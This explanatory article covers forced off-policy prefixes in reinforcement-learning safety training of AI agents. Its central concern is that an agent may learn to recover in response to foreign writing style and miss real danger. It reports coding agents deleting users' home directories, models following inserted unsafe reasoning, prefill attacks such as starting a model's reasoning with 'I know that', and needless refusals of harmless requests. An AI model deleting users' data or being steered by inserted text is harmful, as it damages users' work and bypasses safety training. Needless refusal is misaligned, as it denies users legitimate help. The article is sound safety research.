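# Off-policy prefixes that differ in style from the policy's own outputs as a confound in safety training

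## What a forced prefix is and why trainers use one

A forced prefix is text that developers place at the start of a language model's output during training, so that the model must continue from text it did not generate. Developers of AI agents (language models that run commands, edit files and operate other software) use forced prefixes to train agents on situations they would otherwise rarely encounter, especially dangerous ones. They write a prefix in which the agent has already begun to make a mistake, let the agent continue, and reward it if it recovers. However, the prefix usually differs in style from what the agent would have written, and the agent can learn to respond to that difference instead of the danger.

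### Policies, rollouts, rewards and updates

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. A language model is a policy if the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, which is the framing used in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The policy here is the language model being trained.

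Training runs in rounds. The policy receives a prompt and produces a rollout, which is one complete episode from the prompt to the final answer or action. A coding agent's rollout may take dozens of steps. In each step, the agent reasons briefly and issues a command, and the command's output is added to the text the agent sees next. A test suite, a second model acting as judge or a fixed rule then gives the rollout a score, called the reward. Finally, the training software updates the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account for readers new to the subject.

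Many current recipes score each rollout relative to the policy's other attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often rescaled by the spread. The advantage sets the direction and size of the rollout's effect on the policy's update. Suppose seven of eight rollouts score 1 and the eighth scores 0. The average is 0.875, so before any rescaling the seven get +0.125 each and the failure gets −0.875. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of a group with mixed results as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts and p is the probability that each succeeds. That chance is highest when the policy succeeds half the time, and it falls to zero as p approaches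 0 or 1.

### Why rare hazards leave so little to learn from

Suppose an agent reaches the point of running a destructive command once in 20,000 episodes, and always runs it. Assume for simplicity that all its other rollouts succeed. Then p is 0.99995, and for groups of eight the formula gives 0.0004, so one group in 2,500 provides a training signal about the hazard.

Zhu and colleagues trained coding agents on 64 tasks per update with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per update. The baseline run of their 14-billion-parameter model peaked at update 300, after 153,600 rollouts. At the rate above, the hazard would come up seven or eight times in a run of this size, roughly once every 39 updates, and each time the policy could learn about it from only one of that update's 512 rollouts.

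A failed rollout would also teach the policy poorly. With a single score for the whole episode, it lowers the probability of everything the agent did, including the harmless commands, and it contains no example of an agent coming close to running a destructive command and then backing out. To learn to back out by comparison, the policy needs two rollouts in the same group that both come that close, one of which backs out. If such hazards occur independently, two fall in the same group about once in 14 million groups, and the run has 19,200. In practice hazards cluster, because only some tasks give the agent access to anything valuable. But even if they all occur in the same 1% of tasks, the expected number of groups with two such rollouts is about 0.13 for the entire run.

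Clay and colleagues show how hard it can be to train a behaviour that a model rarely produces. They trained models to produce one particular film quotation and gave a reward only when the quotation appeared in full. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of 40 updates. A smaller model, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The two models differ in more than their starting rates, so these figures do not mark a precise threshold, but a rate of once in 20,000 is a hundredth of the smaller model's starting rate. Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit for near misses can help a model learn a behaviour it almost never produces. Partial credit helps much less with a rare hazard, because trainers cannot give it for conduct in a situation that never came up. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a policy that never reaches a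 state and one that reaches it but gives the right action too little probability. Forced prefixes address the first problem.

The problem is older than language-model agents. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on game-playing agents, pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid catastrophic actions only if they have already tried them. Even after one of the paper's agents had mastered the video game Pong, it did not reliably avoid them. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, and the rate of catastrophes fell only when the experimenters switched learning off. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concluded more generally that plain random sampling, on which "perhaps 99%" of the field's literature then relied, could not provide the guarantees needed for highly reliable systems. The problem's name comes from research on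 self-driving cars. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that the difficulty is in estimating which way to change the policy. Nearly all driving data contribute next to nothing to the estimate. Because the information comes from the few near-crashes, the estimate varies so much that it can mislead the learning.

### Starting the agent partway in

Trainers can start rollouts just before a hazard instead of waiting for the policy to reach it. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *MiRL*, which covers agents that work in a command shell. In a rollout from the beginning of a task, the agent already handles most steps correctly and may never reach the state in which the error occurred. So they start each group of rollouts from a recorded episode, cut off just before a known error, and let the current policy take over. On prefixes it had not seen in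 training, the trained policy repeated the targeted errors 43% to 57% less often on average, and the choice of starting point accounted for 7.9 points on a benchmark of 100 terminal tasks. These were common errors, such as false claims about tests, so the result supports the technique but does not establish how well it works against rare disasters.

The idea is familiar in control engineering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovery policies, which learn to get out of risky regions, whereas ordinary training would only penalise the failure. According to the textbook, they are most useful when telling safe from unsafe is easier than finding the best action.

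Without the forced start, 0.04% of groups of eight attempts contained both outcomes. With it, the share rises to 94% if an agent at the brink backs out in three of ten attempts, and to 57% if it backs out in only one of ten.

A forced prefix is the opening part of a rollout that appears in the model's own turns, although the current policy did not sample it there. The policy then generates the continuation, which begins where the forced prefix ends, at the splice point. A recovery is a continuation that leaves the dangerous course and ends safely.

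For example, a user asks a coding agent to free some space on a full server. In the forced turns, the agent lists the largest directories and finds that one takes up half the disk and has a name that suggests temporary files. A configuration file it opened two steps earlier shows that the nightly job writes the database backups to this directory and that no other copy exists. In the last forced turn, the agent calls the directory clutter and says it will delete it. The forced text stops there, and the policy generates the next step. It may issue the delete command, or it may recover and earn the reward, which requires returning to the configuration file, leaving the directory alone and telling the user what is in it.

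The splice point has to come before the harm. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) pairs stretches of past agent actions with safe next actions, and it excludes every prefix whose earlier steps have already caused the harm, because no next action could then prevent it. For example, an agent that takes over after the backups are gone can apologise, but it cannot recover in the sense meant here.

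Similar accidents have happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that a request as plain as "clean the folder" can hide a command like `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything below it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on several cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, to set up a temporary one, and had deleted the home directory by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar accident, in which an Anthropic model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. Sottiaux also said that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete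 Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). If they are that rare, a model can learn almost nothing about avoiding them from ordinary rollouts.

Trainers can also bring a hazard into training without forcing the agent's own turns. To make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less destructive, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them. Nobody had to write the agent's turns, because the hazard came from the simulated user. This works when the environment can produce the hazard. In the backup example, the hazard is a course of action the agent has taken through its own inattention, so a trainer who does not want to wait 20,000 episodes for it to occur needs another source for those turns.

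### Where the forced text comes from and where it sits

The easiest way to get a prefix is to write it by hand. A few words can be enough to steer the model. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which starting a model's reasoning with "I know that" bypassed its safety training. For longer prefixes, trainers usually use text from another model. The paper's own method, RECAP, starts the policy's reasoning with a passage from a model that is less safe or overly cautious. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) replays a teacher model's steps in agent tasks before the policy continues.

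The text can also come from the policy's own earlier outputs. Zhu and colleagues cut prefixes from rollouts that the policy produced during the same training run. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-ReSET* (2026), a guard model marks the point where the policy's reasoning turns unsafe, and the trainers store everything up to that point as a start for later rollouts. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries first, because the policy keeps changing and prefixes from older copies no longer match the current one's mistakes. Tian and colleagues' prefixes consist of the policy's own steps, except where a teacher model had replaced an earlier wrong step with a corrected one. They chose a teacher from the same model family so that its corrections would stay close to what the policy might have written.

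As for position, the forced text can occupy any part of the model's side of the record:

- its reasoning, where the backup example would have the thought that the directory is only clutter;
- the start of an answer, such as a first sentence that agrees to the removal;
- past turns, meaning whole earlier replies that the agent now finds in its history;
- tool calls, the commands that listed the directories and opened the configuration file.

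A trainer can paste in reasoning and answers because they are only text. If the prefix includes commands, the files on the server must also match what the agent has supposedly done to them. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the saved steps through the same software that executes the agent's live commands, and Tian and colleagues rerun the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the working environment.

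### On-policy and off-policy text

Text is on-policy if the current policy sampled it in the context where it appears, and off-policy otherwise. A policy's own text can therefore become off-policy after further training. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a rollout on-policy in the round in which the policy produced it and off-policy when trainers reuse it in a later round, after the parameters have changed. Moving text to a different context also makes it off-policy. For example, trainers might instruct the policy to play a careless engineer, record what it writes, and then place that text under an ordinary prompt without the instruction. The text is then off-policy even though the policy wrote every word.

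Departures from on-policy text vary in size. *APRIL* (2025) describes a method for saving time on very long rollouts, in which a later version of the policy finishes what an earlier version began. The paper calls this a mild break with strict on-policy training. A page of reasoning written by a human engineer is an extreme departure.

Zhao and colleagues apply the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" to whole trajectories. With a forced prefix, it is clearer to apply them to each part separately, because the prefix is usually off-policy and the continuation is on-policy. Many trainers also use loss masking, which leaves the forced tokens out of the training loss but keeps them in the model's context.

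"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe where a passage came from, not how it reads. A prefix from yesterday's copy of the policy is off-policy but may be indistinguishable from today's output, whereas one from another company's model may differ in sentence length, formatting and how it introduces a command. Here, the policy's "own voice" means wording typical of the policy, and a "foreign voice" means wording typical of another author for the same content.

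### Which cue the agent learns

Suppose a developer wrote the forced turns in the backup example in clipped sentences, while the agent normally writes long, careful plans. After training, the agent stops before the deletion in 98 of 100 such episodes. It may have learned to check what a directory holds before removing it, or it may equally have learned to stop and reconsider whenever the earlier turns do not read like its own. The agent gets the same reward for either habit on the training episodes with forced prefixes.

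Nobody inserts a prefix in deployment, so if the agent reasons its way to deleting the backups, that reasoning will be in its own style. An agent that checks what it is about to delete will still stop, but one that only reacts to text in a different style will have no cue to stop and will delete the backups.

Zhang and colleagues object to external prefixes because a fixed set covers few of the possible failures and differs from the reasoning that the policy produces in use. Wider coverage would not show why the trained agent stops. Even if the prefixes reproduce a hazard in every detail, the agent may stop either because the backups are at risk or because the preceding text does not read like its own.

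## How a model can learn to react to the style and not to the danger

A forced-prefix episode changes the policy only through the reward for its continuation. In the backup example, that reward does not depend on why the agent stopped. The continuation depends on everything in the context, including the configuration file and the directory listing but also the length of the sentences and the way the forced turns introduce a command. If only some of the eight continuations from a prefix back out, the update makes those more probable given that entire context, without singling out the configuration file as the part that mattered.

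The danger varies from episode to episode. One prefix leads up to deleting backups, another to overwriting a colleague's work. If one developer wrote all the prefixes, their clipped phrasing stays the same, and every rewarded recovery can strengthen the link between that phrasing and backing out. The policy could instead learn a general concept of an irreversible mistake, since the episodes have that in common too. But once it recovers in nearly every forced episode, most advantages are zero, and training no longer pushes it from reacting to the phrasing towards reacting to the danger.

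### Counting the episodes

Suppose a training set has 1,000 episodes. In 500 of them, forced text in a foreign voice leads up to a hazard. In the other 500, the policy writes everything itself, and one of these episodes happens to reach a hazard. (At the rate of one in 20,000 assumed earlier, even one is generous.)

| | Foreign voice | Own voice |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 500 | 1 |
| No danger | 0 | 499 |

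The right continuation is to recover if there is danger and to get on with the task if there is none. Suppose this earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. An agent that recovers whenever there is danger earns 1,000 in total. An agent that recovers whenever the earlier text is foreign earns 999, because it fails only in the one ordinary episode that contains danger. An agent that recovers in response to either cue also earns 1,000, because the set has no harmless foreign text.

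Now the trainer adds 250 episodes in which foreign text leads up to something harmless, such as deleting a real cache, and the agent earns the reward by carrying on. "Recover if foreign" fails in 251 of the 1,250 episodes, so training will discourage it. But an agent that recovers only when the text is both foreign and dangerous still fails just once. That agent will delete the backups if its own reasoning leads there. To penalise that, the trainer needs episodes in which text written by the policy itself leads up to something dangerous. The next table shows the number of failures if the trainer also adds 250 of those.

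| The agent recovers if the text is | Failures in the original 1,000 | After adding 250 harmless foreign episodes | After also adding 250 own-voice hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| foreign | 1 | 251 | 501 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 251 |
| either | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Own-voice hazards alone would also not be enough, because an agent that responds to either cue would still get a perfect score. The rules in the table are extremes, and a real policy's probability of recovering will depend on both cues to some degree.

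Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider an agent that could pursue either the intended goal or a proxy for it. They call a situation distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose more than some amount C of the true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, β their share in deployment, and ε the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward there. In the original 1,000 episodes, α is 0.001 for the rule "recover if foreign", so a training run that ends 0.1% short of the best possible return may have produced that rule.

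The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner. Under standard training, the agents went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the mazes to have the cheese off the dish. One episode in 1,000 is below both figures. The percentages do not carry over to language models, which start out knowing far more about danger than these agents knew about cheese, but they are a reason not to rely on a handful of dangerous episodes in the model's own style.

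The same experiments included training methods that favour the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best score. These methods worked with rarer distinguishing mazes, and in the corner task 1% was enough for all of them. With no distinguishing mazes, the methods could help only by editing mazes to create some. Similarly, a trainer whose set contains no hazards in the model's own voice has to create them.

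### What a style-triggered agent would do

The most serious predicted failure is a missed recovery, in which the agent reaches a hazard by its own reasoning and carries on. Language models seem prone to this even without such training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested corrected an error more often when it appeared as someone else's than when the same error was in their own output. On one set of maths problems, models used 179.5% more correction markers (words such as "but" and "however" that announce a change of course) when the error was external, and on another they used 73.6% more. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark varies whose error it appears to be, whereas a forced prefix always sits in the model's own turns and differs only in style. Still, it suggests that models already find errors in their own style harder to correct, and forced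 prefixes in a different style give them no practice with those errors.

The opposite failure is a needless recovery after harmless foreign text. Such text appears in deployment when, for example, a developer replaces the model partway through a long project and the new model continues from the old one's turns. An agent that reacts to style might then stop before a safe deletion, reopen files unnecessarily and ask the user for confirmation. This wastes time but does little harm, and users would probably notice it long before anyone noticed a missed recovery.

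An agent could also learn to do the opposite of whatever the forced prefix was doing. Every forced prefix in the original set leads toward the wrong action, so doing the opposite always earns the reward. If a forced prefix instead shows the agent finding the backups and deciding to keep them, it might then delete them.

Whether harmless episodes prevent this depends on what the inserted text does in them. In RECAP, Peng and colleagues paired harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and harmless requests with overcautious reasoning. A policy that refused after any inserted text would fail on the harmless requests, but a policy that always contradicted the inserted text would succeed in every prefixed episode. Training penalises always contradicting the text only if some episodes contain inserted text that is already on the right course, such as turns leading up to the deletion of files that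 really are a cache.

### Cues other than phrasing

Rewriting the forced turns in the policy's style would not make them indistinguishable from its own. An artifact cue is any feature that marks a prefix as inserted and is not part of the danger, and phrasing is only one of them. Others are:

- text that breaks off mid-sentence. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell that someone has inserted text into their turns. They cut inserted reasoning and answers off mid-sentence, the answers after about 25 words;
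- unusual tags. In the same study, the testing software had added hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded them, and they were visible only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign of who had written the text, and removing them substantially changed the results;
- length. Peng and colleagues' default prefix is 500 words. If all prefixes have the same length, the length itself marks the splice point;
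- tool-call format, for example whether the agent writes full or relative file paths, and whether it chains several commands together or issues them one at a time;
- missing reasoning. If the developer recorded only commands, an agent that normally reasons before each command will find a history in which it never did.

A trainer can easily strip out tags and vary the length. It is harder to remove a difference that doesn't show in any single word, such as a long run of word choices that are each slightly less likely than the one the policy would have made.

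### What favours the shortcut and what works against it

Style is usually the easier cue. The agent can detect it from any sentence of the forced turns, but can recognise the danger to the backups only by connecting the directory with a configuration file from two steps earlier. Training may not even have to teach the agent to detect the difference in style. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models are already much less certain of the next token when they continue another model's text than when they continue their own.

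The confound is stronger when all the prefixes come from one source, because one author's mannerisms then predict danger throughout the training set. A fixed splice position also strengthens it. If the policy always takes over at step four, just after a deletion is announced, it can learn to back out at step four, but its own errors will not always come at that step. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 60% of the first errors in failed maths solutions came after the fiftieth step.

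Experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest that slightly varying the coin's position during training can greatly improve agents' ability to find it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right, and often missed the coin when it was elsewhere. Agents missed it less often when more of their training levels placed it at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Varying the splice point should help in the same way, but it addresses only one of the cues that a forced prefix carries.

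The shortcut also depends on recoveries being similar across episodes. An agent can stop and express doubt in almost any dangerous episode without knowing what the danger is. In mathematics, by contrast, noticing that a partial solution is foreign does not help a model complete it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on hard maths problems that came with the opening of a correct solution. Training only on these prefixed problems also improved performance on the same problems without the opening. Their full method, which mixes both kinds of problem, still worked when the openings came from a different model family. So what a policy learns after foreign text can carry over to episodes without it.

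Setlur and colleagues also prove that any optimal policy for their mixed training is optimal on the original problems. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution, which some optimal policy could have written. A dangerous prefix violates this assumption. The result covers only policies that reach the exact maximum, and a policy that follows "recover if foreign" can remain after training if it scores within a thousandth of that maximum.

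Trainers can make recovery more like mathematics by requiring specifics, as in the backup example, where the agent also has to tell the user what is in the directory. This rules out empty expressions of doubt, but phrasing unlike the agent's own could still prompt it to look in the directory.

The model's existing dispositions also make the shortcut less likely. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified text as not its own, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it changed course. If danger already makes a model somewhat more likely to change course, training can strengthen that tendency instead of creating a new one.

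One of Peng and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this, because its training set was completely confounded. They put another model's unsafe reasoning in front of every harmful prompt and nothing in front of the harmless ones. A policy that had learned only to refuse after foreign text would have been no safer on harmful prompts without it. But on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request and had no prefix here, the trained model was safer than one trained without prefixes. It also refused more harmless requests, so its caution extended well beyond foreign text.

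Safety was higher still when only some of the harmful prompts had a prefix. The paper attributes this to the fully prefixed model never learning to begin safe reasoning by itself. The experiment is evidence against a pure style trigger, but in an easy case, because the harmful request is stated in the prompt, whereas the backup agent has to infer the danger from a file.

### Earlier forms of the problem

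Forced prefixes are a response to an old difficulty in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. The expert's demonstrations cover only the situations the expert reaches, so a learner that makes one mistake may face unfamiliar situations and make more. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a learner with error rate ε on the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains again with these answers added to the data.

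A forced prefix also puts the learner in bad situations, but someone else has led it there. This can cause a different problem, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) identified in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a network learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to treat the light as the cue to brake, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian even though it has seen plenty of pedestrians in the recordings.

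Ordinary validation does not reveal this error, because the brake light and the braking also occur together in recordings held back from training. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation in which networks that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than networks that did not, yet had nearly twice as many collisions. By the same reasoning, a high recovery rate on new prefixes from the same source is poor evidence that the agent responds to danger. De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, for example by switching the light on and off and observing whether the expert's braking changes.

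Later work has mostly dealt with particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading cue is the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find which features do not influence the expert, then hide those features from the learner.

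In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a robot with a small correction module that learns from a human operator's interventions. If the module sees the action that the main model has planned, it can cancel that action and try to imitate the operator from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes this problem, and they solve it by withholding the planned action from the module. They still regard causal confusion in general as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Trainers can't use the same solution for forced prefixes, because the same words carry both the unfamiliar style and the danger. Their only option is to vary style and danger independently.

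The closest precedent in language models is a study of self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems paired with correct ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting the attempts it was now producing itself. On programming tasks, the same recipe raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty code from 47.3% to 59.8%. But revising its own code lowered the trained model's accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas revision had raised the untrained model's accuracy by 3.0 points.

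Missed recoveries would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The fixed maths attempts came from the same model before training, so they probably read much like the trained model's own attempts, and the model may have begun to make different mistakes. The two programming results also come from different sets of problems.

Kumar and colleagues' figures are also relevant to needless recoveries. A model trained only on successful corrections turned a right answer into a wrong one on 19.6% of problems, compared with 15.8% before training. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right cut this to 2.2%, but genuine corrections also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%. With the paired data, the same addition brought both figures to zero. Harmless foreign episodes could likewise teach a policy to carry on regardless of danger, so a trainer who adds them should check that recoveries from real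 danger do not fall.

The paper's own method, SCoRe, trains the model on its current attempts and gives a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Scores rose from the first attempt to the second by 4.4 points in maths and 12.2 in programming. Training on the model's own attempts was not enough by itself. Under plain reinforcement learning, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which can earn as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

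Yang and colleagues later had a model compare its failed solutions with a reference solution, find its first error and write a one-step correction. The model therefore wrote all of the training text, which consists of its work up to the error followed by the correction. After further reinforcement learning, accuracy on a benchmark of olympiad-level problems rose by nearly 14%. The method works because a model often fails at hard maths problems and so has many errors to correct, whereas rare hazards provide almost none.

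## What training on another model's prefixes has shown

The main evidence on recovery training with another model's text comes from RECAP, which Peng and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026. They first tested how reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, respond to inserted reasoning when they haven't been trained to resist it. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from there. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 36.4% on average. An opening from the safest of the five instead raised the smallest model's score from 14% to 51%. Qwen3-4B, a model from outside this group, normally gave safe answers about 95% of the time. That fell to 77% after the unsafe opening and to 84% after the opening from the safest model,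 whose own score was only 72%.

Untrained models therefore tend to follow inserted reasoning, whether it helps or hurts. If a trained model reliably abandons that reasoning, the training is probably why, but we would still need to find out exactly what the model has learned to abandon.

### How RECAP works

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests come with a forced 500-word prefix in the model's reasoning, but none of the maths problems do.

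For harmful requests, the prefixes come from DSQwen-7B, a model with weak safety training. It generated five passages of reasoning for each request, and Peng and colleagues kept one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe or, if there was none, the one it rated least likely to be safe. For harmless requests, they fine-tuned a copy of DSQwen-7B on safety examples until it often refused these too, and used its reasoning for the refusals as prefixes. In both cases, a policy that continues the prefix without correcting its reasoning will give a bad answer.

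The reward depends only on the final answer. One model rates the safety of answers to harmful requests, another rates whether answers to harmless requests actually help, and maths answers are marked right or wrong. The policy gets no extra reward for saying that the prefix is wrong or not its own, and the loss excludes the prefix tokens.

The policies were DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from its own model R1. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts on which all rollouts do well or all fail. The baseline run used the same 5,000 prompts without prefixes, so the prefixes are the only difference.

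### Results with and without a prefix at test time

The scores below are percentages of safe answers, except in the last two rows, where they are percentages of helpful answers to harmless requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and each score is an average over three runs.

| Test | DSLlama-8B, DAPO | DSLlama-8B, RECAP | DSQwen-14B, DAPO | DSQwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
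| StrongREJECT with unsafe prefix | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest (harmless) | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Fortress (harmless) | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |

Both policies gained 17 to 20 points on the test most like training, where unsafe reasoning precedes the policy's own. The training prefixes came from DSQwen-7B and the test prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B, so the policies had not merely learned to recognise one model's output, though the two DSQwen models are closely related.

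WildJailbreak and the harmful part of Fortress disguise their requests, for example as role play, and neither test inserts any reasoning. RECAP still gained 12 to 18 points on them. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose or stayed level, so the gains did not come from needless refusals. Three human annotators re-scored 250 answers and judged 92.8% of RECAP's and 82.0% of DAPO's to be safe, close to the automatic judges' figures. RECAP also beat its baseline when Peng and colleagues replaced the graded safety reward with a yes-or-no one, and when they replaced DAPO with ordinary GRPO.

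### Varying the share, length and content of the prefixes

To find out which features of the prefixes matter, Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B on only the harmful and harmless requests and used prefixes only with the harmful ones. A prefix therefore always indicated a harmful request, unlike in the main runs. The first comparison varied the share of harmful requests that had a prefix.

| Share with a prefix | StrongREJECT with unsafe prefix | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest (harmless) | Fortress (harmless) |
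|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |

Peng and colleagues chose to prefix 50% of the harmful requests as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. Compared with that, prefixing all of them gave slightly better results on the jailbreaks but worse results on the harmless requests. Going from 75% to 100% raised the score on the test with inserted prefixes but lowered every other score in the table, which fits their view that a model trained this way comes to rely on the prefix.

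In the 25% row, where a quarter of the harmful requests were prefixed, the model gained nearly eight points on the test with inserted reasoning, most of the largest gain seen at any share. On jailbreaks without inserted reasoning, it did no better than the baseline. A policy that had learned to recover only from inserted text would also produce this pattern, and a trainer who ran only the prefixed test would have called the training a success. The result does not establish that the model had learned this, because jailbreak scores vary a good deal between experiments. In another experiment, with different harmful requests, the model trained without prefixes scored 63.40 on WildJailbreak, compared with 69.15 in this one.

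Lengthening the prefixes from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.85 to 83.71. At 700 words, that score fell to 80.55 and helpfulness on XSTest dropped from 91.20 to 86.80, although the Fortress safety score was highest, at 86.45. This comparison cannot separate the effect of dangerous content from the effect of style, because a longer passage of unsafe reasoning contains more of both.

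The content of the prefix made the largest difference. The model scored 89.50 on WildJailbreak when trained with unsafe prefixes, 63.40 without prefixes, and 33.85 with safe prefixes, whose reasoning already leaned towards refusal. Peng and colleagues explain that a policy can earn the reward by going along with a safe prefix, so it never has to learn to correct anything.

The runs with safe prefixes also bear on the confound, because a policy that refused after any inserted text would have earned full reward in them, just as in the runs with unsafe prefixes. After training on safe prefixes, the model gave safe answers to only 57.83% of the StrongREJECT requests with an unsafe prefix, compared with 82.42% for the model trained without prefixes, so it had evidently not learned to treat inserted text as a signal to refuse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because safe prefixes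 would give little training pressure toward any new rule in a model that already follows inserted reasoning.

### What RECAP says about style and danger

The gains of 12 to 18 points on jailbreaks without a prefix show that, for this kind of danger, these models did not learn to react only to text in a style unlike their own. A policy that had learned only that might even have done worse than plain DAPO on these jailbreaks, because it trained on only half as many harmful requests without a prefix.

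The models' reasoning provides similar evidence. GPT-4o was used to identify passages in which a model revised an earlier claim or recognised that something it had written was unsafe. On WildJailbreak, DSQwen-14B's reasoning contained such passages in 74.2% of cases after RECAP and 43.9% after DAPO. The model wrote all of that reasoning itself, so this is the closest the experiments come to measuring recovery from its own text. In one Fortress example, a user spelled out a request for a gun part in circled letters. Both models deciphered the request, but the DAPO model went on looking for designs, while the RECAP model wrote "But wait" and turned towards a refusal, with no text from another model in its context. A single example can only illustrate the behaviour, and the 74.2% may include reflection unrelated to recovering from unsafe reasoning.

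Peng and colleagues also measured when the first such reflection came after an unsafe prefix. Only 31.1% of first reflections fell in the first quarter of the continuation, and 12.0% fell in the last. They take this as a sign that the model does more than detect where the inserted text ends. The timing is evidence against an immediate reaction to that boundary, but a model that generally distrusted text it didn't write could still react late, because the prefix stays in its context throughout.

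Two attacks designed to defeat RECAP are less informative about the cue. In one, unsafe text replaced the model's entire reasoning, leaving it to write only the final answer. DSLlama-8B stayed safe 98.08% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.29% after DAPO. In the other, the attacker told the model to start afresh and then inserted the same unsafe opening again. After three rounds, RECAP still scored 97.44 and DAPO 69.65. These results are impressive as a defence against inserted text, but a policy that distrusted foreign text would pass both tests as easily as one that recognised danger.

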